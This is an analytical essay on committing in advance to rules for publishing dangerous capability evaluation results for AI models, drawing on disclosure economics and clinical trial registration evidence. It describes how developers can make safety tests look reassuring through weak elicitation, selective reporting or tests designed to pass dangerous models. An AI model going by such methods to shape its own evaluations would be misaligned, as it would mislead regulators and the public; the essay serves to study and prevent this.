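# Committing to publication rules before dangerous capability results are known

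## What can be fixed before a dangerous capability test is run

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests on their own models, often shortly before release, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. They usually also decide how much of the results others can see. A publication rule, set before anyone knows the result, states what the developer will publish about it, to whom, by when and with what exceptions. The rationale is that a developer cannot tailor its disclosure to a result it has not yet seen.

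### The tests and where the results go

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, lists dangerous capabilities that include hacking, knowledge useful for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation and the automation of AI research. Evaluators cannot test for these by attempting the harm itself. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual alternative. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safer tasks that require the same skills) and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, this triggers an action, such as holding it back until the developer has dealt with the risk.

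When a model fails a dangerous capability test, the result is reassuring only if a model that cannot do the proxy task also cannot do the dangerous one, and if the testers tried hard enough to draw out its abilities. This effort, called elicitation, includes better prompts, extra tools, further training and attempts to get past the model's refusals. Weak elicitation produces a low score, so a developer who wants a low score does not need to falsify anything. Even careful testing has limits, and the Singapore agenda acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

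*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes several kinds of test. Automated question sets need the fewest resources. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden file on a target computer. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to the question that matters, but they take so long that the institute uses them only when quicker tests have already found something worrying.

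Developers, government institutes, independent researchers and specialist outside testers such as the non-profit METR all run evaluations. Results reach outsiders in three main ways. Developers publish a system card (or model card) describing a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release. They also publish periodic risk reports, which cover the risk from all of a company's models. Finally, they may share results in private briefings, typically to governments. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, similarly recommends matching disclosure to the audience. The public would get the least detail, trusted bodies such as governments would get more, and the developer would get the full findings, including the vulnerabilities it has to fix.

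Readers of a system card can seldom compare it with a second account. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on AI benchmarks of all kinds. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported one, the developer gave none of the basic settings needed to reproduce the result, and outsiders gave only 16.6% of them.

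### Withholding and hype

Motivated withholding means keeping back a result because it harms the holder's interests, whatever reason the holder gives. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy that ties test results to safeguards, so a bad result can oblige a company to spend money and delay a launch. It can also attract regulators and bad press. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the underlying problem as a market failure in which the company pays for the precautions while much of the harm would fall on third parties.

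There is little direct evidence of the motive, and the best of it comes from research on social impacts such as bias and carbon emissions rather than weapons. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) combines a survey of published evaluations with interviews of developers' staff. Developers reported least where a negative finding could hurt their reputation or bring in regulators, and one employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

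Reporting on dangerous capabilities has had similar gaps. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the disclosures of the time and found that Meta had summarized its weapons-related tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users and gave no method. DeepSeek's model card for V3 contained no safety evaluation. Neither case proves that a company hid results, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company never ran a test or ran it and did not publish the results.

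Motivated hype, the opposite fault, is presenting a result as more impressive or alarming than the evidence supports because doing so serves whoever holds it. A model that could help build a weapon must be very capable, and customers and investors pay for capability. Suspicion of such hype became common in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic issued unusually stark warnings about their own systems. ABC News, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), asked what the companies stood to gain, and Serazio (2026) described such warnings as marketing in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Uljan Sharka, who runs a European competitor and so has his own interest in discrediting the companies, told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that their safety talk was "a big lie".

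Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks the suspicion is plainly mistaken, because the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and researchers with no stake in the industry are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe at 10% or higher. This is a good argument that the general warnings are sincere. It does less to show that a company has described a particular test result accurately, since people who sincerely believe in a danger can still overstate one piece of evidence for it. Sincerity is also hard to check from outside. Publication rules instead address whether a claim goes beyond the test numbers, which anyone who has those numbers can check.

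The same developer can feel both pressures because it has several audiences. It benefits from a low score on a biology test when dealing with a regulator or its own safety committee, and from a high score on almost any test when dealing with customers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, collects complaints of both kinds. One is that some developers published danger results only for models with safeguards already switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it might prove once users find ways round them. Another is that, on general benchmarks, some companies tried out several variants of a model to fit the test, or compared their scores with outdated ones from competitors. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that the more market access, regulation or reputation depends on a score, the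 stronger a firm's incentive to influence how the score is produced.

### The test, the conclusion and the publication

An invented study makes it easier to see what a developer could settle in advance. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model helps beginners with laboratory biology. It recruits 200 people with at most an undergraduate science degree. Half may use the internet, and the other half may use the internet and the model. Each person tries to grow a harmless virus, as a proxy for more dangerous work, and graders who do not know which group a person belonged to record who succeeded. The company's safety framework sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must take further measures, at an uplift of 30 percentage points. (The figure comes from the sample text in McCaslin and colleagues' standard, where it is one of five warning signs, any three of which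 would raise the model's risk rating.)

The company can first fix the test and its analysis, including the number of people, the task, the graders, the amount of elicitation and the statistic. Pre-registration means depositing such a plan, with a date, before seeing any data, and medicine has long expected it of clinical trials. These choices can decide the outcome. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent finding or reverse it. It also describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

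The AI Security Institute is one exception. Before it gets access to a model, it writes its methods, a draft report and the headline statements it expects to make. It leaves final prompts out of the plan because testers have to tune those to each model. The institute says it does this more because of time pressure and quality control than to prevent bias. The reviewers it mentions are its own research directors and external advisers, so insiders can check the plan. Carro, Burnell and colleagues have since proposed a general protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*, arguing that no established one exists.

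The second thing to fix is the conclusion that each possible result would support. Suppose 20 of the 100 people with only the internet succeed, and 38 of the 100 who also had the model. The uplift is 18 points, and with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points to just over 30. The company could truthfully report that the uplift was well below its threshold of 30 points if it wanted a quiet launch, or that the model nearly doubled beginners' success rate if it wanted attention. To prevent this, it could declare beforehand that an interval wholly below 30 rules the capability out for this task, an interval wholly above 30 confirms it, and an interval containing 30 leaves the matter open and requires a larger study. Under that rule, the company would have to report the result in this example as unresolved.

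McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar standard to guard against "goal-post shifting". A report earns full marks only if it states which results would have overturned its conclusion and discloses whether the company registered those conditions beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also proposes recording the decision criteria before the company decides whether to deploy.

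Neither step requires a company to publish. A company can pre-register a study with a government institute, follow the plan exactly, reach the agreed conclusion and still not release the results. The reporting standard applies only to reports that companies choose to issue. A company therefore also needs a separate rule, set before the test, for what it will publish.

A company needs a rule for publishing test results that is separate from its rule for releasing models, because the first determines who knows what a model can do and the second determines who can use it. A company can release a model and withhold the result, which leaves the public exposed to dangers it doesn't know about. It can publish the result and withhold the model, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare, but outsiders can't check the claim, and "too dangerous to release" is good advertising. If it withholds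 both, its staff may be using a powerful model every day that nobody outside the company has heard of.

### The seven parts of a publication rule

A complete publication rule has seven parts. The table fills them in for the invented study.

| Part | What it settles | Entry for the invented biology study |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event sets the rule in motion | The first participant enrols, whatever the study goes on to find |
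| Content | What the company must disclose | Success rates in both groups, the uplift with its interval, the number of participants, every departure from the plan, and which of the three agreed conclusions applies |
| Audience | Who gets what | The public gets everything in the row above; a government AI security institute also gets the full protocol and transcripts |
| Deadline | By when | 60 days after the study ends or the company abandons it, or on the day of the model's release if that is sooner; until then nobody at the company describes the result in public |
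| Permitted exceptions | What the company may leave out | Laboratory instructions and prompts that defeat safeguards, but never the success rates or the conclusion |
| Who decides | Who rules on an exception | A biosecurity reviewer outside the company, who signs a public statement that each omission fits the permitted list |
| Changes | How the company may alter the rule | By dated public notice with reasons; no change applies to a study that has already enrolled anyone |

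The choice of trigger affects whether disclosure depends on what the test finds. The rule in the table is result-independent, meaning that it requires the same form of disclosure whatever the result. Since the deadline runs from enrolment, the rule also covers a study that the company stops halfway because the early numbers look bad. A promise to publish only if uplift reached 30 points would be result-dependent, meaning that the amount disclosed would vary with the result. Results just under 30 points would go unpublished, and the company would have an incentive to land there.

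The deadline row bans early statements to limit hype, since an executive could otherwise describe the result in an interview weeks before anyone could read the figures. The last two rows matter because a promise means little if the company can rule on its own exceptions or rewrite the promise once the data are in. Some flexibility is still reasonable. McCaslin and colleagues accept that evaluators may change their interpretation after registering it, since new factors come to light, provided they acknowledge the change openly.

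A publication rule set in advance does not cover tests the company decides not to run, and a strict one might even discourage testing. It also cannot make up for a badly designed test.

### The honest reason for secrecy

Some results should stay partly secret for safety reasons, not commercial ones. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which named the problem, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the types it describes apply closely to AI testing. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without those details, because knowing that a method works can be enough for a capable person. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger that was already public and so saves an attacker the search.

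In the invented study, the task instructions might carry a data hazard if the virus were more harmful. Even the success rates, which seem harmless, could lead to a headline announcing which model is best at helping beginners grow viruses. That headline would be an attention hazard, so even the part of the table marked "never" carries some risk. Secrecy is risky too, because Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

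ISED would withhold weapons-related test questions and methods for defeating safeguards, and have evaluators describe how they built the test instead. It would also keep many ordinary test questions private, because a model that has trained on them can pass without having the skill. McCaslin and colleagues let a company remove hazardous detail if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party vouches for the removed material in the published report. Their sample of a censored test question blacks out the pathogen and the procedure but keeps the question's difficulty ranking and the approximate length of each missing passage, so readers can still judge how demanding the test was.

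Agreement on these points is still some way off. What to share was still an open question when the government evaluators' network met in early 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's account of the meeting. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has convened a group to draft voluntary reporting conventions for biology tests. The group is invitation-only and does not publish its membership.

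A company can cite safety to hide either a dangerous protocol or an embarrassing number. Outsiders see the same blacked-out page in both cases, and a company with an honest reason cannot easily prove it. Advance rules are meant to help by naming the legitimate exceptions before anyone knows which results they will cover, and by giving the decision to someone with nothing to lose from publication. Showing that they do help would require evidence that people bound by such rules publish unwelcome results they would otherwise have withheld, and do not overstate striking ones, without releasing dangerous details. It would also require evidence that these people keep following the rules the first time that hurts their interests.

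## Theory: when silence gives a result away and when it does not

Since around 1980, economists have studied a problem similar to the developer's, in which a seller knows how good a product is and a buyer does not. Their models apply to AI if the developer is the seller, a regulator or customer is the buyer, and the product's quality is the result of a dangerous capability test. In the earliest models, a publication rule is unnecessary under certain conditions, because others can infer a bad result from the developer's silence.

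### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or label it vaguely ("at least three"), but may not lie, since the buyer can count the apples after the sale.

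Buyers might at first assume that a box without a label holds the average of 50 apples. A seller with 80 apples would then lose money by staying quiet, so he labels his box, and so does anyone with more than 50. The remaining unlabelled boxes hold 50 or fewer and average 25, so sellers with 30 or 40 apples want to label theirs too. The average falls to about 12, then to 6, and the process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when a missing label means an empty box. Grossman reached the same conclusion more directly by arguing that if the box held even three apples, the seller could have said so.

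The argument does not depend on competition, reputation or repeat customers. Grossman left these out on purpose to give the seller every reason to hide what he knows. He wanted to know what laws that require disclosure add to laws against lying, and in his model they add nothing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but misreport none. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. The result rests on the demanding condition that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

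AI testing often doesn't meet this condition or several others. Outsiders can rarely check a published score the way a buyer can count apples. Grossman's buyers also agree on what is good, whereas a developer's audiences may want opposite results, so there is no single worst result to infer from its silence. Disclosure is free for Grossman's sellers, but it may not be for developers.

If publishing has even a small downside for developers, they will hide some results even when everyone knows that a result exists. Suppose results fall on a scale from 0 (alarming) to 1 (reassuring), with every value equally likely, and a developer's payoff is the value readers assign to its result. Publishing reduces that payoff by 0.1, perhaps because someone has to remove hazardous detail. If developers hide everything below some point t, readers will value an unpublished result at t/2, the average of what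 is hidden. A developer whose result is exactly t does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t − 0.1 = t/2, which gives t = 0.2. Developers therefore hide the worst fifth of results, even if the safety reason for secrecy is genuine.

Readers also have to infer that silence means bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. On average, senders accurately guessed how receivers would react. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards get little feedback of that kind, because withheld results usually stay hidden.

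### When nobody can be sure that a result exists

The assumption whose failure is most damaging for AI is that buyers know the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He explained that shareholders can't tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look the same as one with no news.

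The same scale shows how much this hides. A developer holds a test result with probability p. Otherwise it has none, perhaps because it never ran the test. It publishes results above t and keeps quiet about the rest, so readers who see silence face a mixture: developers with nothing to report, whose models average 0.5, and developers hiding a result, whose models average t/2. Weighting the two groups by size, readers value silence at

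((1 − p)/2 + pt²/2) / ((1 − p) + pt).

A developer whose result is exactly t must gain nothing by publishing, so this value equals t. Solving gives t = (√(1−p) − (1−p))/p.

| Chance that the developer holds a result (p) | Share of results it hides | Share of silent developers who are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 1% | 99% |

Developers' ability to hide bad results shrinks only slowly as readers become more certain that a result exists. Even when readers are 99% sure, a developer can still hide the worst eleventh of outcomes. Hiding also hurts honest companies. When readers think a result is 50% likely to exist (p = 0.5), they value a company that ran no test at 0.41, below the average of 0.5.

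Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, worked out how the threshold for hiding news moves and noticed one way managers expose themselves. If investors learn bad news on their own and the manager then releases information showing that it is less bad than they feared, they can infer that he had been withholding that information. An AI company would expose itself in the same way if users found that its model gave dangerous help and the company responded with an old internal test.

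Announcing a test can therefore matter more than promising to publish everything. Outsiders can't enforce that promise, because a company that breaks it looks the same as a company with nothing to publish. An announcement made before the test starts raises p to 1 for that test, and in the model nothing then stays hidden, whether or not the company promised to publish. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved a related result in *Bayesian Persuasion*. If the audience knows which test the sender chose and can verify whatever the sender reports, letting the sender conceal results makes no difference to the outcome.

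The announcement works this way only if it comes before the company knows the result. It must also cover all the company's tests, since otherwise the company can announce only the ones it expects to go well. It needs an end date too, or the company can withhold a result by saying the test is still running. Even then, a company could hide results if disclosure is costly or readers are trusting, so a duty to publish keeps some value.

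### Twenty tests and one headline

Developers usually have many results, and they can create hype without saying anything false by choosing which ones to publish. In Milgrom's model of this problem, a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's findings, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how many findings there were and assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst he has seen. A reader of a press release can be fooled, because he doesn't know how many results the developer had.

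Suppose a new model is no better than its predecessor at anything dangerous, and the company compares the two on 20 independent tests, each with the customary 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one test shows a false advance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The company could publish only that test and truthfully report a striking result. Readers who know there were 20 tests can easily correct for this by requiring each to pass at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall risk back to about 5%.

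Selection can also make a real effect look larger or smaller, whichever suits the company. In the invented biology study, the model raised beginners' success rate by 18 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 6 points. If 18 points were the true effect and the company repeated the study 20 times, the largest measured uplift would average about 30 points and the smallest about 6. The company could use the largest in an alarming announcement and the smallest in a reassuring filing. No company would run 20 trials of 200 people each, but automated tests are easy to repeat, and re-scoring one trial in several ways takes little effort. Because those re-scorings use the same data, selecting among them would mislead less than selecting among 20 independent tests.

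A researcher's selection of evidence doesn't always harm the audience. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023), an experiment on how researchers choose their samples, describes a model in which a researcher can pick the subjects, who gets the treatment, or which results to report. The evaluator knows this, and whether the selection hurts her depends on how reluctant she was to accept the researcher's claim. Readers can sensibly discount a selected result only if they know how much choice the researcher had. They can learn this from a plan deposited in advance, provided the plan lists every test and the report accounts for each.

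### Rules that give away what they hide

Readers also draw inferences from secrecy rules. Suppose a company publishes every evaluation except those in which a model crosses its capability threshold, on the grounds that these reports contain hazardous material. Even if only 10% of models cross, anyone who knows the rule and sees no report for an evaluated model knows that it crossed. This is an extreme case of a result-dependent rule. Some industry reporting schemes risk a milder version of the problem because their tiers vary with the result.

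The company could hide the crossings by withholding some harmless reports as well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models cross. If the company also withholds a random tenth of the 900 harmless reports, 190 models have no report, and 100 of those crossed.

| Harmless reports withheld too | All reports that readers lose | Chance that a model without a report crossed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
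| 25% | 33% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 18% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

Most of the reduction in suspicion comes from withholding the first few harmless reports. Withholding a tenth of them nearly halves the suspicion, while going from half to all of them lowers it by only eight points and leaves readers with no reports. Even full secrecy only returns readers to the 10% they would have assumed anyway.

The cover is also unstable. A company with a harmless result doesn't want readers to think there is a 53% chance that the result is dangerous, so it would rather publish, and unravelling begins again. To prevent that, the company would have to arrange in advance for a lottery or an outside body to decide which reports to withhold, and accept undeserved suspicion when a harmless result is withheld. Even then, delaying a launch or suddenly tightening security could give the result away.

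For most tests, a simpler solution is a rule that doesn't depend on the result. The company always publishes whether the model crossed the danger threshold and never publishes the dangerous method, so nobody can infer the result from silence. This does reveal when a model has crossed the threshold, which is a problem if that fact alone would attract attackers. Where that risk is serious, the company could publish the same short notice for every model and give every result to a government institute. Promising to publish results for harmless models and keep the others secret can't work, because silence would then reveal that a model is dangerous.

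### What a company can commit itself to

In the models of Grossman, Milgrom and Dye, the sender chooses what to reveal after seeing the result. *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025), a set of teaching notes, contrasts these with models in which the sender commits to a disclosure strategy before seeing anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow, who built the standard commitment model, cite medical research as an especially clear real example of such commitment, because major journals will consider only randomized trials that were registered before enrolling any subjects.

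"Bayesian Persuasion" takes as its main example a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation but may decide what to investigate. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A thorough investigation would lead her to convict 30% of them. The prosecutor instead designs one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows how he designed the investigation, but each of the 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so convicting is still as good a choice as acquitting.

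The same problem arises if the prosecutor is a developer and the judge is a regulator. The regulator thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being safe and allows release if that chance is at least 50%. The developer announces its test in advance and publishes every result. The test passes all the safe models and three-sevenths of the dangerous ones, so 60% of models pass. Every model that fails is dangerous, but so are half of those that pass, even though the developer has kept every promise about publication. The obvious way to build such a test is to make little effort to elicit dangerous capabilities. A publication rule therefore protects readers only if somebody without a stake in the result has also judged the test.

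Whether commitment helps readers depends on what they can check. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) reports an experiment in which 384 students played a version of the prosecutor's game. A ball was red with probability one in three. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for guessing correctly. The sender publicly committed to a rule for sending messages, then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule. The experimenters varied the probability that the original rule would stand.

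In one version of the game senders could lie, and in the other they could withhold information but not lie. The theory predicts that stronger commitment gives receivers more information when senders can lie and less when they can't. Without commitment, a sender who can't lie has to reveal everything, by Grossman's argument, but with commitment he can choose in advance to be vague. The students' behaviour moved in both predicted directions. The theory also predicts that the two versions are equally informative under full commitment, but receivers learned more when senders couldn't lie, partly because some senders seemed not to notice that commitment gave them any advantage.

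Advance rules are thus most useful when outsiders can't check results, as is usual in dangerous capability testing. But when outsiders can check, a company that writes its own rule may use it to tell them less.

Forcing companies to publish can discourage testing. In Dye's model at p = 0.5, readers value a silent company at 0.41. A company that tests and can hide bad results averages 0.59, because it publishes the good results and stays silent about the rest, so it gains by testing. If a law requires it to publish every result, silence means only that it ran no test, and readers value a silent company at 0.5. Testing also yields 0.5 on average, minus the cost of the test, so a company that cared only about appearances would stop testing. Real companies also test to improve their models and because customers or governments ask, so the effect should be weaker in practice. A duty to publish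 still works better alongside a duty to test, or with regulators who treat an untested model as dangerous.

### The temptation to break the rule

A promise that is the best plan before a test may no longer be the best action afterward, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Fréchette and colleagues built this problem into their game through the secret revision, where in theory the sender will undo any commitment that no longer suits them. If senders in this game can lie and the commitment has less than a one-half chance of standing, receivers should learn nothing from any message.

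A company gains more by hiding a bad result when readers trust it to publish. Without a rule, readers in Dye's model at p = 0.5 value silence at 0.41. If they believe that a company always publishes, they take silence to mean that it ran no test and value it at 0.5. A company with a result of 0.1 then gains 0.4 by hiding it, instead of 0.31. The gain is larger for worse results, so a penalty big enough to deter hiding in the average case will fail for the most dangerous models. Announcing the test removes much of the problem, because readers can then no longer take silence to mean that there is no result.

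Companies can also avoid breaking a rule by rewriting it, and some have changed their rules under pressure. Barring changes for studies already under way helps, but a company can often guess from earlier models which way the next result will go, so it may be tempted to change the rule before the test begins.

### When several groups hold the same finding

The analysis so far has assumed that one party decides what to publish. If several developers discover the same dangerous technique, the one most willing to publish decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this produces too much disclosure even if every party wants only the common good. They adapted the idea from auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth.

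In the unilateralist's curse model, each of N people estimates an action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person gets it wrong 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that someone acts is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. If the four instead averaged their estimates and acted together, they would wrongly act about 2% of the time.

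The curse also works in reverse. When any one party can block an action, the most pessimistic party decides, and too little happens. A publication process that gives several reviewers a veto would therefore err towards secrecy, even if the reviewers were honest. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act or block alone. They can do this by pooling their reasoning, allowing for the possibility that they are the outlier, or deferring to a shared institution. Pooling is awkward here because the dispute may be about whether to share a dangerous result at all. A common publication rule, agreed before anyone has a finding, would be a form of deference that doesn't require sharing the result.

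*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the history of people acting alone doesn't favour the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection has force for publication because the model assumes that everybody errs at random around the truth, while companies with a shared commercial interest may all err in the same direction. An employee who publishes against the group's wishes is then correcting a bias. The curse is a reason to agree in advance on how to handle hazardous technical details, but a much weaker reason to suppress the fact that a model failed a safety test.

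### What the models predict

Records of actual testing could show whether the models' predictions are wrong. Some predictions compare announced tests with unannounced ones, which outsiders can't count, so those predictions have to be checked in fields where records later came to light.

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Results go missing less often when outsiders know that a study took place | Registered studies vanish as often as unregistered ones |
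| Fixing the analyses in advance lowers the share of striking findings | Planned studies report as many striking findings as unplanned ones |
| Claims that outsiders can check later are more restrained | Claims go just as far beyond the evidence when someone will soon check them |
| When a rule silences only dangerous findings, observers infer them from the gaps | Rivals and attackers fail to notice the silence |
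| Companies loosen their rules mostly when a result nears a threshold | Changes come at random, or tighten the rules as often as they loosen them |
| A duty to publish without a duty to test leads to fewer or weaker tests | Testing holds steady or grows after the duty begins |
| A hazardous finding held by several groups comes out even if most of them object | Groups keep such findings secret for years without a shared rule |

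## Registered research: what changed and whether plans were followed

Medicine offers the best check on these predictions, because drug regulators hold records of trials that never reached a journal. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. Researchers can therefore compare the results companies submitted with those that journals published. Few other fields have such records, so outsiders usually can't tell how many studies went unpublished.

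### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

*Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, summarizes a 2008 study in which the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2002. FDA reviewers judged 38 trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials but 14 of the other 36, and 11 of those 14 articles presented the result as positive. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's reviews. The articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the FDA's data did.

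Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

| Drugs and FDA verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
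| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer drugs, negative | 15 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Honest reporting of trials with unwelcome results rose from about a tenth for the older drugs to nearly half for the newer ones, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit halved. The researchers measured benefit as the gap between drug and placebo groups, in standard deviations of the patients' scores. For the newer drugs, this gap was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, an exaggeration of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

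The bias also varied from drug to drug. In the older group, sponsors (the organisations responsible for trials) published every fluoxetine (Prozac) trial but left two-thirds of the bupropion trials unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that fluoxetine was 10% less effective in the FDA's data than in the journals, and nefazodone 41% less. A doctor comparing these two drugs from published articles would have seen a nearly accurate figure for fluoxetine and a badly inflated one for nefazodone.

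The rules changed between the two periods. Requirements to register trials took hold in 2005, and the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors to post results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. In Turner and colleagues' list of 30 newer trials, all 22 with a registry number reached a journal, but six of the eight without one did not. This fits the prediction that results go missing less often when outsiders know that a study exists. The evidence is weak, though, because five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and may reflect one programme's habits. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, and a large trial is harder to hide.

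Registration did not guarantee an accurate article. The two negative trials that journals presented as positive both had registry numbers.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Registration should also reduce hype, since a researcher who has publicly named one main outcome can't easily swap it for a more flattering one. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this effect in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, supported each one with more than $500,000 a year. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later were registered before publication, and none of the 30 earlier trials were.

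Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure by which a trial is supposed to be judged, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones (8%). Kaplan and Irvin think the main reason is that researchers could no longer choose which outcome to emphasize. Seven of the earlier papers never identified a primary outcome. Of the 25 later trials, all registered, 12 showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to lead with those measures, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, close to the rate before 2000.

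That last comparison is the most persuasive part of the study, because it concerns what the same trials could have reported under looser rules. The before-and-after gap is harder to interpret. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other causes. The share of trials that used placebos barely changed (60% before, 64% after), so the gap doesn't come from newer trials comparing drugs with effective treatments, which would make success harder. Journals' preference for good news can't explain it either, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. But approvals of new heart drugs have declined since about 1998, so there may have been fewer good drugs to test.

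In their paper's trial lists, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured intermediate signs, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. These signs are easier to change than the number of heart attacks, but this does not account for the gap in success rates. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

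Deaths from all causes point the other way. Death is hard to redefine, so registration should make little difference to how often trials find that a treatment saves lives. Yet five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths, and at most one of the later ones did. The numbers are too small to be sure, but they suggest that the later treatments were themselves less effective.

The third check is whether researchers registered their outcomes before the trials started. Most could not have done so on ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, because 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. These researchers did declare an outcome before they published, so registration still committed them publicly, but only after their trials were under way.

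A success rate of 8% is also low for large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, which covers many areas of medicine, found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Some of the fall in heart trials may therefore be due to chance or something particular to the field.

### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Registration can commit a researcher to very little, because an entry may record only that a study will take place and its general topic. In the invented biology study, the company could register a plan to test whether its model helps beginners and still decide afterwards what counted as growing a virus. A pre-analysis plan sets the hypotheses, measures and statistical tests in advance.

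In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) compared the two practices in economics. They checked 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one crosses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Without p-hacking, about as many results should fall just above the threshold as just below it. An excess just above it suggests that researchers p-hacked or left out results that fell short.

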